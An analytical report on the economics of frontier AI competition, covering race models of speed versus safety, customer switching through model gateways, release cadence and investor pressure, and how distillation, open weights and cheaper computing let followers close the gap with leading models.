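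All these protections are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot inspect a model for hidden faults, and its developer may not be able to either. Askell and colleagues also doubt that an industry can easily create the missing rules by itself. They note that the American nuclear power industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the American chemical industry's safety programme, possibly because a government regulator backs the nuclear body and can impose penalties.

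### What newer models confirm and reverse

Economists returned to these questions in 2025 and 2026, mostly with models of a race to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more companies share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction of its own resources to speed, and the risk of disaster rises. This result agrees with that of Armstrong and colleagues.

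When enough companies compete, they keep racing even though each expects the AI to do more harm than good. In an article from her university, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a company would suffer from a disaster whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that a worse catastrophe does not deter two rivals if both suffer it regardless of who causes it. Making the one that causes it pay, or sharing the prize, can deter them.

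Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the hurry comes from competition for the prize and how much comes from each company ignoring the danger that its speed creates for the others. Gan considers three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance is 4.1%.

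Removing the prize contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk. Removing it after the other cause closes less of the gap, and the contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, that average falls to 44%.

These percentages depend on inputs that nobody has measured. The 18-month and 75% figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that companies would choose to spend half their computing capacity on research. The contest's share is therefore whatever part of that assumed speed the other forces don't account for.

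Gan's policy results depend less on the exact figures. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only partially, and most of the benefit is lost. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about a company that can credibly commit to caution, because in their model its competitors slow down in response.

The clearest reversal occurs when companies can observe and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the leading company is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits. If both keep level with safety research, they avoid this risk, but their profits grow more slowly.

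In one of the paper's examples, a company's progress raises its own profit at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. Safety research moves at half a company's top speed. Three outcomes are possible, depending on the hazard, the rate at which disasters strike during a race:

- Below 0.5, both companies race. Racing together raises profit growth by (2 − 1) × ½ = 0.5 compared with pacing together, which more than makes up for the danger.
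- Above 1, racing for ever stops being stable. A company that holds back while its rival races gives up 2 × ½ = 1 in growth, and the danger now costs it more than that.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing can last. The companies would both prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

So competing companies may slow down without government intervention if they consider the danger great enough. But a leader already far ahead of safety research may keep racing anyway. The rates in the example also have no natural unit, and nobody knows which of the three cases describes AI today.

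Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy can make an agreement harder to keep. If companies can hide new models for a while before releasing them, a company that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of danger, pacing survives only if models stay hidden for a short enough time. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that teams are safer when they know less, but their teams make a single choice and have no agreement to protect.

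Gan's model also covers the case where every company publishes its discoveries immediately. Nobody can get ahead, so companies slow to the pace they would choose jointly. In practice, companies publish later and less completely, and publishing also helps foreign rivals.

Competition can even make companies launch too late. Choi and colleagues study two companies that can launch now or run tests first and launch later. Companies are tempted to launch early when the first to market keeps more customers, especially if both products are likely to share the same strengths and flaws. A company has less need to beat a rival whose product is likely to prove unsafe and leave the market. But when ordinary testing reveals little, each company may prefer to wait and learn from the other's launch. They find that a moderate risk that the product is unsafe leads to premature launches, a higher risk leads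 to too few launches, and a very high risk keeps both companies out whether they compete or not.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also tested the race on people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which gave the same game to language models, describes the rules. In each round, a player moves forward 1 step safely, at a cost, or 1.5 steps unsafely. Each unsafe move raises the chance that the player loses everything. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the player in front takes the prize. In the experiment with people, players' unsafe choices depended on whether they were behind and on what their opponent did.

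The risk in that experiment fell only on the player who took it, so the results cannot come from players leaving the harm to others. The results suggest that being behind has an effect of its own. However, the researchers found these patterns by exploring the data afterwards rather than by testing a preregistered prediction, and a short game is very different from running a company.

### When companies compete on safety

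All the models of premature release assume that speed wins customers. If customers care more about whether a product works, the same rivalry can push companies to test more.

A company may lose far more from a failure than anyone else does. Bard's mistake about a telescope hurt almost nobody, but it cost Google's parent company billions in market value, so the company's share of the harm in the delay formula was far above 100%. The profit lost by waiting can also be negative, meaning that another week of testing raises profit. A business that wants an AI agent to pay its invoices will probably accept a later launch, and pay more, if the agent makes fewer mistakes.

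Askell and colleagues accept much of this. If customers know how safe a product is, they will refuse to buy a dangerous one or pay less for it. A company that expects to deal with them for years also has a reason to protect its reputation.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) formalises the argument. One developer supplies a model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it in customer-service chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice or insults someone, the agency bears the cost. An agency that makes its chatbot safer has lower costs and wins business from the others. Because it ignores their loss, it invests more in safety than would maximise the agencies' combined profits. In a race to launch, by contrast, ignoring rivals' losses leads companies to hurry.

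However, Tsoy finds that the developer at the top of the chain may invest too little in safety, because it has to share the gains from a safer model with the agencies. The analysis covers only ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes. And a level of safety above the one most profitable for the industry may still be lower than the public would want.

Anthropic's leaders speak of a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a safety practice, gains customers or staff as a result, and so pressures competitors to follow. Safety frameworks are the usual example. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by the following May. The timing fits the argument, but governments were asking for such documents in the same months, so competition may be only part of the reason. A framework is also easier for competitors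 to copy than a month of testing.

Both arguments can be right, but about different harms. Competition improves safety when failures appear quickly, hurt the paying customer and are easy to trace to one product, and when the customer can switch to a safer one. It weakens safety when the harm falls on third parties, appears late or exceeds what the company could pay, and when an early launch brings a lasting advantage. A single model can pose both kinds of harm. Its developer may test thoroughly for invoice errors, which customers will notice within days, but spend less on finding out whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

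Switching costs affect both the value of being first and the value of caution. If customers rarely switch, the first company to sign them up keeps them and has less to fear from a later failure. Easy switching makes a lead less durable and a failure more damaging, which should favour caution. But a company then also loses customers as soon as a rival offers a better model, and if those customers judge mainly by ability and price, another week of testing becomes harder to justify.

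## How customers and investors reward frequent releases

Switching models is easiest for businesses that use them through their own software. The software names a model in each request it sends to a developer's API, so a programmer can move to that developer's newest model by editing one line. Moving to a rival takes more work because each developer has its own request format, access key and bill. Routing services, also called gateways, remove most of that work. A business connects its software once to a service such as OpenRouter or Vercel's AI Gateway, which passes requests to models from many developers and sends a single bill.

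A gateway also lets a business send difficult requests to an expensive model and simple ones to a cheap one. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, found that its customers' busiest workloads used more than 30 models on average. Customers using open-weight models showed no loyalty to any one developer.

Usage of AI models can shift within weeks. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's share of the tokens passing through Vercel's gateway rose from under 1% to 17% in May 2026. In June, GLM 5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, became one of the most used on the gateway two weeks after its release. Google's share fell from 24.0% to 10.7% in July. Some customers try new models on the day they launch. When TypeSafe AI launched its Jev model, the share of teams that tried it on the first day was more than twice that of any other recent launch, according to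 Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*.

### How long a model keeps its traffic

According to *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026), Vercel reported in November 2026 that AI models had a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic ran on models less than two months old. If "half-life" has its usual meaning, a model with 8% of the traffic today would have 4% in six weeks and 2% in twelve.

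Vercel draws its figures from the requests that pass through its gateway, so they reflect what customers do rather than what they remember doing. More than 200,000 teams had used the gateway by the time of an earlier report. Rapid turnover of models on the gateway does not mean that customers are leaving their suppliers at the same rate, because a business that replaces Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 is still Anthropic's customer.

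The gateway's growth also makes models look shorter-lived. Traffic grew by 20% in May and 29% in June. If it grew at either rate for two months and all the added traffic went to new models, between 31% and 40% of tokens would run on models less than two months old, even if no existing customer switched. Vercel's figure was more than half, so either many customers did switch or traffic was growing faster by then. Faster growth is quite possible, since weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose by 37% in two weeks of November.

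Token counts also give cheap models a lot of weight. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* that open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August but received only 14% of the spending. A developer can lose much of its traffic share and still keep most of its revenue.

Tunguz measured turnover by counting customers instead of tokens. Five months after customers start using a model, between a high single-digit percentage and about 40% of them are still using it. For ordinary business software, Tunguz assumes a figure of about 90%, which is generous. The measure also counts customers who upgrade to the same developer's next model as lost. Still, a developer cannot sell one good model for long, because most of the customers who adopt it will have moved to something else within half a year. The developer wants them to move to its own next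 release.

### GPT-6 Astra's first two weeks

A new AI model can win business quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and about two weeks later it accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company. Anthropic's Claude Fable had about 8%. These figures come from a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). That same week, OpenRouter's users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

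Ramp's figures compare two model lines rather than whole companies. Anthropic also sells Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and many of its customers had never moved up to Fable. OpenRouter's figures do compare the companies, but its customers are unusually ready to switch. Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three* describes them as developers looking for the cheapest useful model from a very large selection. Sacra expects application teams already on Vercel's platform to use Vercel's gateway, and large companies that want to control employees' access to run their own gateways internally.

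| Source | Whose use it covers | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Teams building software on its platform | Tokens and spending through its gateway | Chat subscriptions; direct purchases from developers |
| OpenRouter | Developers and companies buying through its API | Tokens and spending through its service | The same, and companies' in-house gateways |
| Ramp | US businesses using its cards and bill payment | Payments to AI suppliers | Most foreign companies; large companies using other payment services |

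OpenRouter handled 3.13 quadrillion tokens in the year to November 2026, but its *State of AI 2026* (2026) acknowledges that OpenRouter "isn't the whole market". Ramp's sample includes more than 85,000 businesses (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), but it leans towards technology companies because Ramp's card is popular in Silicon Valley (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*).

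Ramp also tracks the share of businesses that pay each supplier any amount, and those shares barely changed after Astra's launch. In August, 43.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the shares were 44.8% and 40.6% by October, a slightly larger gain for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

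Both results can be true because many businesses pay both companies. In October, 56.8% of businesses paid for some AI product. The Anthropic and OpenAI shares add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses must have paid both, which is half of those that paid for AI. These customers don't have to cancel anything to try a new model. They can send more work to whichever supplier is ahead and move it back a month later. A successful launch therefore brings in money quickly, but that money may not last. Spending on OpenAI's tokens grew by only 2.1% from September to October, and spending on Anthropic's by 0.5%.

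### Why many companies change slowly

A large company may need months to switch AI suppliers, while a start-up can do it in an afternoon. If the company has promised its current supplier a minimum amount of spending, it saves little by leaving before the contract ends. Its security staff must check where a new supplier stores data and who can read it. Its programmers have also written instructions and tests to suit the old model's behavior, so even a better model can break a working process. Some investors told Reuters that Astra was not a serious threat to Anthropic, partly because replacing an established supplier to large companies takes so long.

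Fable 5 ran into some of these obstacles, although Ramp had called it the best model ever to reach the market. Anthropic told customers that it had to retain data from their use of the model for 30 days, which some companies' rules don't allow. Kharazian blamed this requirement and the price for the model's disappointing uptake. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reported that a month after launch, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending with the company. A month later, its share of spending was still about 11%.

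Many customers kept using an older model after a newer one in the same line came out. Anthropic released a newer Sonnet at the end of June, but the older Sonnet 4.6 had the second-largest share of businesses' spending on Anthropic's models in July, according to a Ramp ranking that Willison reproduced.

Managers can speed up a switch between models by choosing which one employees get by default. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut its AI spending nearly in half in the first part of 2026 while usage kept rising. It sent routine tasks to cheaper open-weight models unless an engineer chose otherwise, cxm.world (2026) reported. Reusing stored text between requests saved roughly as much as changing models did. Other companies told Ramp they had set defaults to limit the use of frontier models. Such defaults help cheap models spread and slow the adoption of expensive ones.

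Customers also have limited time to compare models. Zhen Lu, chief executive of the cloud company Runpod, told CNBC that "model fatigue" had become a real problem, according to IT之家. Executives and technical staff must keep comparing prices and abilities to avoid falling behind. Suresh Vasudevan, who runs the start-up Clockwork Systems, said his company might test only five of the ten models it wanted to compare for a task, because the tests use expensive computing. OpenRouter added about 1.8 models a day in 2026, far more than any customer could test properly.

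Customers ignore many launches, and this fatigue could either discourage developers from releasing so often or push them to release more. If a customer tests only five models, a developer needs its model to be among the five, and a recent launch is one way to get noticed. Lu complained that companies constantly have to make noise. Ahmed Abbasi of the University of Notre Dame said that developers use launches to remind customers that they are innovating at least as fast as their rivals.

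A developer can also gain share without taking customers from rivals, because much of the spending is new. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that businesses spent $177 billion on deploying AI in 2026, more than four times the whole market a year earlier. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and benefits from a high estimate, but even much slower growth would leave many first-time buyers to win. By February, Anthropic was winning about 70% of first-time buyers in direct contests with OpenAI, and the share of Ramp's business customers that paid Anthropic rose from 7.94% to 34.44% in the year to April, according to VentureBeat (2026). Much of that growth came from the coding agent Claude Code.

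The customers who spend the most are probably among the quickest to switch. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from business customers. Most of that 1% are technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital. In October they spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI, while the median business spent $16.32. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and these teams have the skills to test a new model and switch to it by changing a setting. An AI developer can therefore gain a lot from frequent releases even if 90% of businesses hardly notice them.

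### Consumers and personal agents

Most chatbot users open the app they already have and never choose a model from a list. The app often picks one for them. OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT overnight, and many users will notice only that the answers have changed. A rival with a slightly better model has to persuade each of them to download another app, form a new habit and perhaps give up their saved conversations. Companies that already own popular apps or phone software can place an assistant where people will see it, or include it in a subscription customers already pay for.

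Personal agents make switching harder still, because the user must connect them to email, shopping and other accounts before they can do much. Meta and OpenAI both launched one in September 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta can promote Muse to people who use Facebook and WhatsApp every day. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI first offered its agents, called dots, to customers on more expensive plans, then extended them on December 2 to subscribers paying $20 a month. Those subscribers already had a history of using ChatGPT.

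Zuckerberg's figure counts accounts, and some of those 10 million people may have tried Muse once and forgotten it. But both companies had reason to hurry, because an agent that has learned a person's habits is hard to replace. So consumer competition gives a company more reason to be early with a new kind of product than to update its model every few weeks. An update still matters when it makes the agent noticeably more reliable, since people won't let an agent shop for them if it keeps ordering the wrong thing.

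### Paying for computing while a model ages

A company spends the money to train a model before releasing it. It can recover that money only from sales, and rivals soon offer something better. Tunguz calculated that the average frontier model stays in first place for 41 days. Developers also reserve chips and data centres long in advance, often for years, and must pay on schedule whether or not their current model is selling.

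A hypothetical company has promised to pay $500 million a month for computing. A new model brings in $800 million in its first month, and sales then fall by 20% each month as customers leave, to $640 million, $512 million and then $410 million. From the fourth month, sales no longer cover the computing bill. Each new release restores sales to $800 million but costs $300 million in extra training, testing and marketing. The table shows the company's average monthly profit or loss, in millions of dollars, at different intervals between releases. Each of the last two columns changes one assumption.

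| Months between releases | Sales fall 20% a month | Sales fall 10% a month | Sales fall 20%, but a release costs $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −300 |
| 2 | 70 | 110 | −80 |
| 3 | 51 | 123 | −49 |
| 4 | 15 | 113 | −60 |
| 6 | −58 | 75 | −108 |

The company earns the most by releasing every two months. If customers leave half as fast, it earns more by waiting three months, and it can wait six and still make a profit. Switching costs therefore strongly affect the pace of releases. The fixed cost doesn't change which interval is best, because the company pays it on any schedule, but it turns the smaller profit of a slow schedule into a loss, which a company with little cash may not survive.

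Expensive releases have the opposite effect. When each one costs $600 million, the company loses least by waiting three months, and releasing every month is ruinous. The example leaves out rivals' reactions. If every company speeds up its releases in response to the others, each model's sales will fall sooner, and all of them will have to release more often just to maintain their positions.

### Growth, profit and the stock market

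Investors usually track AI companies by annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's passed $40 billion in July. The figure rises quickly after a good month, but later months may not match it because customers can easily switch providers.

OpenAI's revenue that summer is the best evidence that a launch can pay off quickly. Its annualised revenue rose 35% to $40 billion within the third quarter, which adds over $850 million to monthly revenue. The Financial Times, quoted by Willison, credited the July launch of GPT-5.6 with reviving the company after a slow start to the year, though some of the increase may have come from customers who would have signed up anyway.

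Growth is also expensive. In the same quarter, OpenAI's revenue exceeded $10 billion for the first time, but its operating loss widened from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by 钛媒体. The company was spending about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Rike and Buchanan (2026) noted in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that more than half of its revenue came from businesses. Unlike most software companies, an AI developer pays for substantial computing each time someone uses its product, so a popular model can increase losses if the price is too low.

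Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, selling shares at $83 each, and ended its first day of trading worth more than $1.27 trillion. That is nearly 20 times its annualised revenue in July, so buyers were paying mainly for future growth. Anthropic had told investors to expect revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. When a company's share price depends this much on future growth, a rival's launch can worry investors even if current sales are fine. Within about two weeks of Astra's release, some prospective investors were reconsidering whether Anthropic still led the business market, and Anthropic was considering a new model in response.

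By contrast, Sam Altman confirmed on September 12 that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because concerns about AI safety made it a bad time. Reuters judged that this relieved some of the pressure on OpenAI in the race to the public markets. It had no obvious effect on OpenAI's release schedule, and the company kept launching models every few weeks that autumn. A listing may add to the pressure to release, but an unlisted company still has rivals, computing bills and private investors who expect a return.

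Investors were also becoming less patient about profit. Rising interest rates make distant profits worth less today, and people familiar with Anthropic's thinking told Reuters in September that the company had discussed how to balance spending on new models against becoming more profitable. Customers had given investors another reason to worry. Fortune reported that the heaviest spenders cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, and that the price businesses paid per token had fallen 41% since March. Ramp suggested that summer holidays might explain part of the cut, and by October this group's spending had risen well above its July level.

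Shares tied to AI then fell sharply. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Investors were still interested in the industry's leading companies, and Anthropic's shares rose by about 17% at the opening of their first day of trading later that month.

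In principle, pressure for profit should lead to fewer releases, since a company can save money by training less often and selling each model for longer. Customers' reluctance to pay for the best model should have the same effect. The Financial Times argued that if this reluctance lasted, it could radically change a business that had put most of its development money into ever larger models.

So far, the pressure seems to have changed what companies release more than how often. Of Anthropic's four launches between Reuters' report in September and the company's listing in November, three were in cheaper lines than Fable. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra and advertised a cost of $2.89 per task, about 5% of the figure for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest Fable model. 钛媒体 read this as a message to investors that OpenAI's losses would shrink. A cheaper model can win customers and,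 if it also costs less to run, improve margins, so a company under pressure for both growth and profit has a reason to release one as soon as it can.

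## How cheap computing, data and copying shorten a lead

A developer can charge premium prices for a new model only until a rival offers something as good for less. That now happens within months, even though the best models cost more to build every year, because catching up costs less than leading. The leader pays for the largest training run so far and for the failed experiments along the way. A follower aims for a level already reached, and by the time it starts, methods have improved and chips are cheaper.

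### Leading costs more, matching costs less

The cost of training a frontier model usually means the cost of computing for its final training run, which covers electricity and the chips' depreciation during the run. This cost grows 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. The computing used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while a dollar spent on chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives about 3.4, close to the reported growth in cost. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracked only the most expensive run to date and found a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars, which is closer to a doubling every year. Both trends rely on outside estimates because companies seldom publish what a run cost. The final run is also only part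 of the development cost. Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of that cost for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

The cost of matching an earlier model depends partly on how much computing the training takes. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that this amount falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times. The range is wide because developers rarely disclose how much computing they used, and because benchmarks (standard tests of a model's ability) soon become too easy to show progress over several years. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates of 3 to 60 times a year. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks only at models that reached a given level with less computing than any before them. This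 selection suits the question of how quickly followers can catch up, but it leaves few models from which to estimate a trend.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of running a trained model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest market price at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Better software accounted for about a threefold fall each year, and cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins accounted for the rest. Over the same period, running the best model available became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length.

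Epoch AI has reported that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level. Gundlach and colleagues think earlier estimates were higher partly because they used the price per token, which doesn't account for recent models needing more tokens.

In a hypothetical example, a leader spends $100 million on computing to train this year's best model. If spending grows at Epoch AI's rate, next year's leader spends $350 million. A follower that only wants to match this year's model a year later needs a tenth of the computing and gets 1.49 times as much computing per dollar, so it pays about $7 million. If software improves only twofold in the year, the follower pays about $34 million.

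### How followers catch up

Better algorithms are the cheapest advantage to copy, because a follower that understands an idea can use it for little money. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with an advance, and the others then work out what it did and build it into their own models. The follower mainly needs to know that a method works. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. A little over four months later, DeepSeek's R1 matched its scores on several benchmarks. Leaders respond by publishing less, but followers can still learn from staff who change jobs and from what customers can see of the product.

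However, a follower with few chips may gain less from the same idea. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, researchers compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less computing in small training runs and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger.

A follower can rent computing from a cloud company with spare chips, without the leader's help. Leaders make this harder by reserving capacity years ahead, and American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If a follower can afford a tenth of the leader's computing and software improves tenfold a year, it can match the leader's model after twelve months.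 At MIRI's rate of 60 times a year, the wait is just under seven months.

Data may matter more than algorithms. Epoch AI suspects that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, such as carefully filtered web text and exercises written for the tasks a model should learn. Followers can collect public text themselves and buy the rest from specialist suppliers. They can also use synthetic data, which is text that a model has written for training. A leader can keep its collection secret, but it cannot stop a rival from filtering the same web pages or generating exercises with its own model.

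Distillation requires the most from the leader, because the follower must be able to query the leader's model. The follower then trains its own model on a very large number of the answers. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the model BERT while using 3% of the computing used to train BERT.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study by an economist at the Bank of Italy, reports that Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. These focused on reasoning, tool use and coding, the areas in which Moonshot later reported the best results for its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3.

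Training a model on another model's answers is less useful for long tasks. Reinforcement learning gives a model practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which it doesn't get by only imitating another model's correct steps. If a copy has a small chance ε of going wrong at each of T steps, its chance of going wrong at least once is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With ε at 0.5%, that is about 10% over 20 steps and 63% over 200. Taboga adds that a copy may still score well on benchmarks, which are what investors look at.

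Leaders try to block distillation by hiding the model's full reasoning, the most valuable part to copy, and showing customers only a summary. They also slow down accounts that seem automated and disrupt the networks that disguise who is asking, and some add classifiers like the one on Fable 5. These measures make copying more expensive, but a leader cannot stop it completely while it sells answers to the public.

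Observers disagree about how much distillation contributed to K3. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats K3's weak results on hacking tests as support for such allegations. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation contributed relatively little, if anything, and credits Moonshot with careful work on data, algorithms and scale. The hacking results are not enough to decide between these views, because a company that copied nobody but trained its model little on hacking could get the same scores.

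The remaining route is to build on open weights. A follower downloads a model, skips pretraining and spends its money on post-training. This works only if a developer near the frontier publishes its weights. The American leaders keep their best models closed, but they cannot stop others from publishing, and a single release gives every other follower the same starting point. OpenAI and Google have also released smaller open-weight models, and Nvidia has published training data and recipes for some of its own.

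### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models as the number of months since the best closed model was as good as today's best open-weight one. Epoch AI did this for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. It counted an open-weight model as matching an earlier closed model unless the closed one was significantly better. The gap averaged four months, compared with three in its previous study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

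That rule favours the followers. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher than the closed one, the gap grew to six months. The gap in points gives a similar estimate. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, which is almost seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

The choice of benchmark matters even more. *How far behind are open models* (2026) uses 17 benchmarks and sets target scores on each, usually five percentage points apart. The gap is the time between a closed model first reaching a target and an open-weight model doing so. It is four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers of open-weight models may be training towards the public tests, either deliberately or because they fail to remove the questions from their training data. The private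 results could also exaggerate the gap, since testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to protect the questions, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores.

The same study found that the gap had been growing since January 2025, but Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models took half as long to catch up in each new era of AI as in the one before. The two findings are at least partly compatible, because Cloutier and colleagues timed how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of an era, such as the first reasoning model. By the time a follower matches that model, the leaders have usually released something better, so the follower can match it sooner than before and still be further behind the newest one.

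The gap between open-weight and frontier models also depends on the skill tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability because the gap there is how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with today's best attacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months by October 2026 on a separate set of hacking tests. On its overall measure, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

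Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trailed the best American models varied even more. On the Artificial Analysis index, it was comparable to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks, while Zvi guessed six months in *On Kimi K3*. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, those models took full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while K3 did so in none.

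For a company setting prices, the most useful estimate is of the gap on its customers' own work, which is probably longer than public benchmarks suggest. All these estimates also leave out models that companies have built but not released, so a leader's technical lead may be longer than its commercial one.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, threatened OpenAI's lead by roughly matching o1 on mathematics and science for about one twenty-seventh of the price of o1-preview. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on computing to train the base model, and later said the reinforcement learning cost $294,000. Outside estimates for training GPT-4 are around $79 million. DeepSeek's figure for the base model leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and analysts have questioned its reported costs.

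Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was near the frontier in both ability and price. It used about twice as many tokens as a typical model on the Artificial Analysis tests. Running the full set cost $2,437, 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol but nearly four times as much as with Grok 4.5, a slightly weaker model. K3 also produced text at less than half the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Taboga compared share prices around the two releases, from January 24 to 27, 2025, and from July 15 to 17, 2026.

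| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens sent / returned | $0.55 / $2.19 | $3 / $15 |
| Price of an OpenAI rival | $15 / $60 (o1-preview) | $5 / $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not yet listed | −35.1% |

The market as a whole fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies lost the most. After R1, investors sold Nvidia because they feared that cheap training would reduce demand for chips. K3 did not raise that fear, but it added another capable supplier at existing prices. This was worst for companies like Zhipu and MiniMax that also sold near-frontier models and had little else to offer. Alibaba also has a large AI laboratory, but it has shops, cloud services and existing customers as well.

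That reading is plausible, but the share prices do not prove it. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also marking down chip shares and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga did not try to separate the effect of either model. The fear about chips turned out to be wrong, at least over the next year or so. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later, as cheaper models led people to use far more AI.

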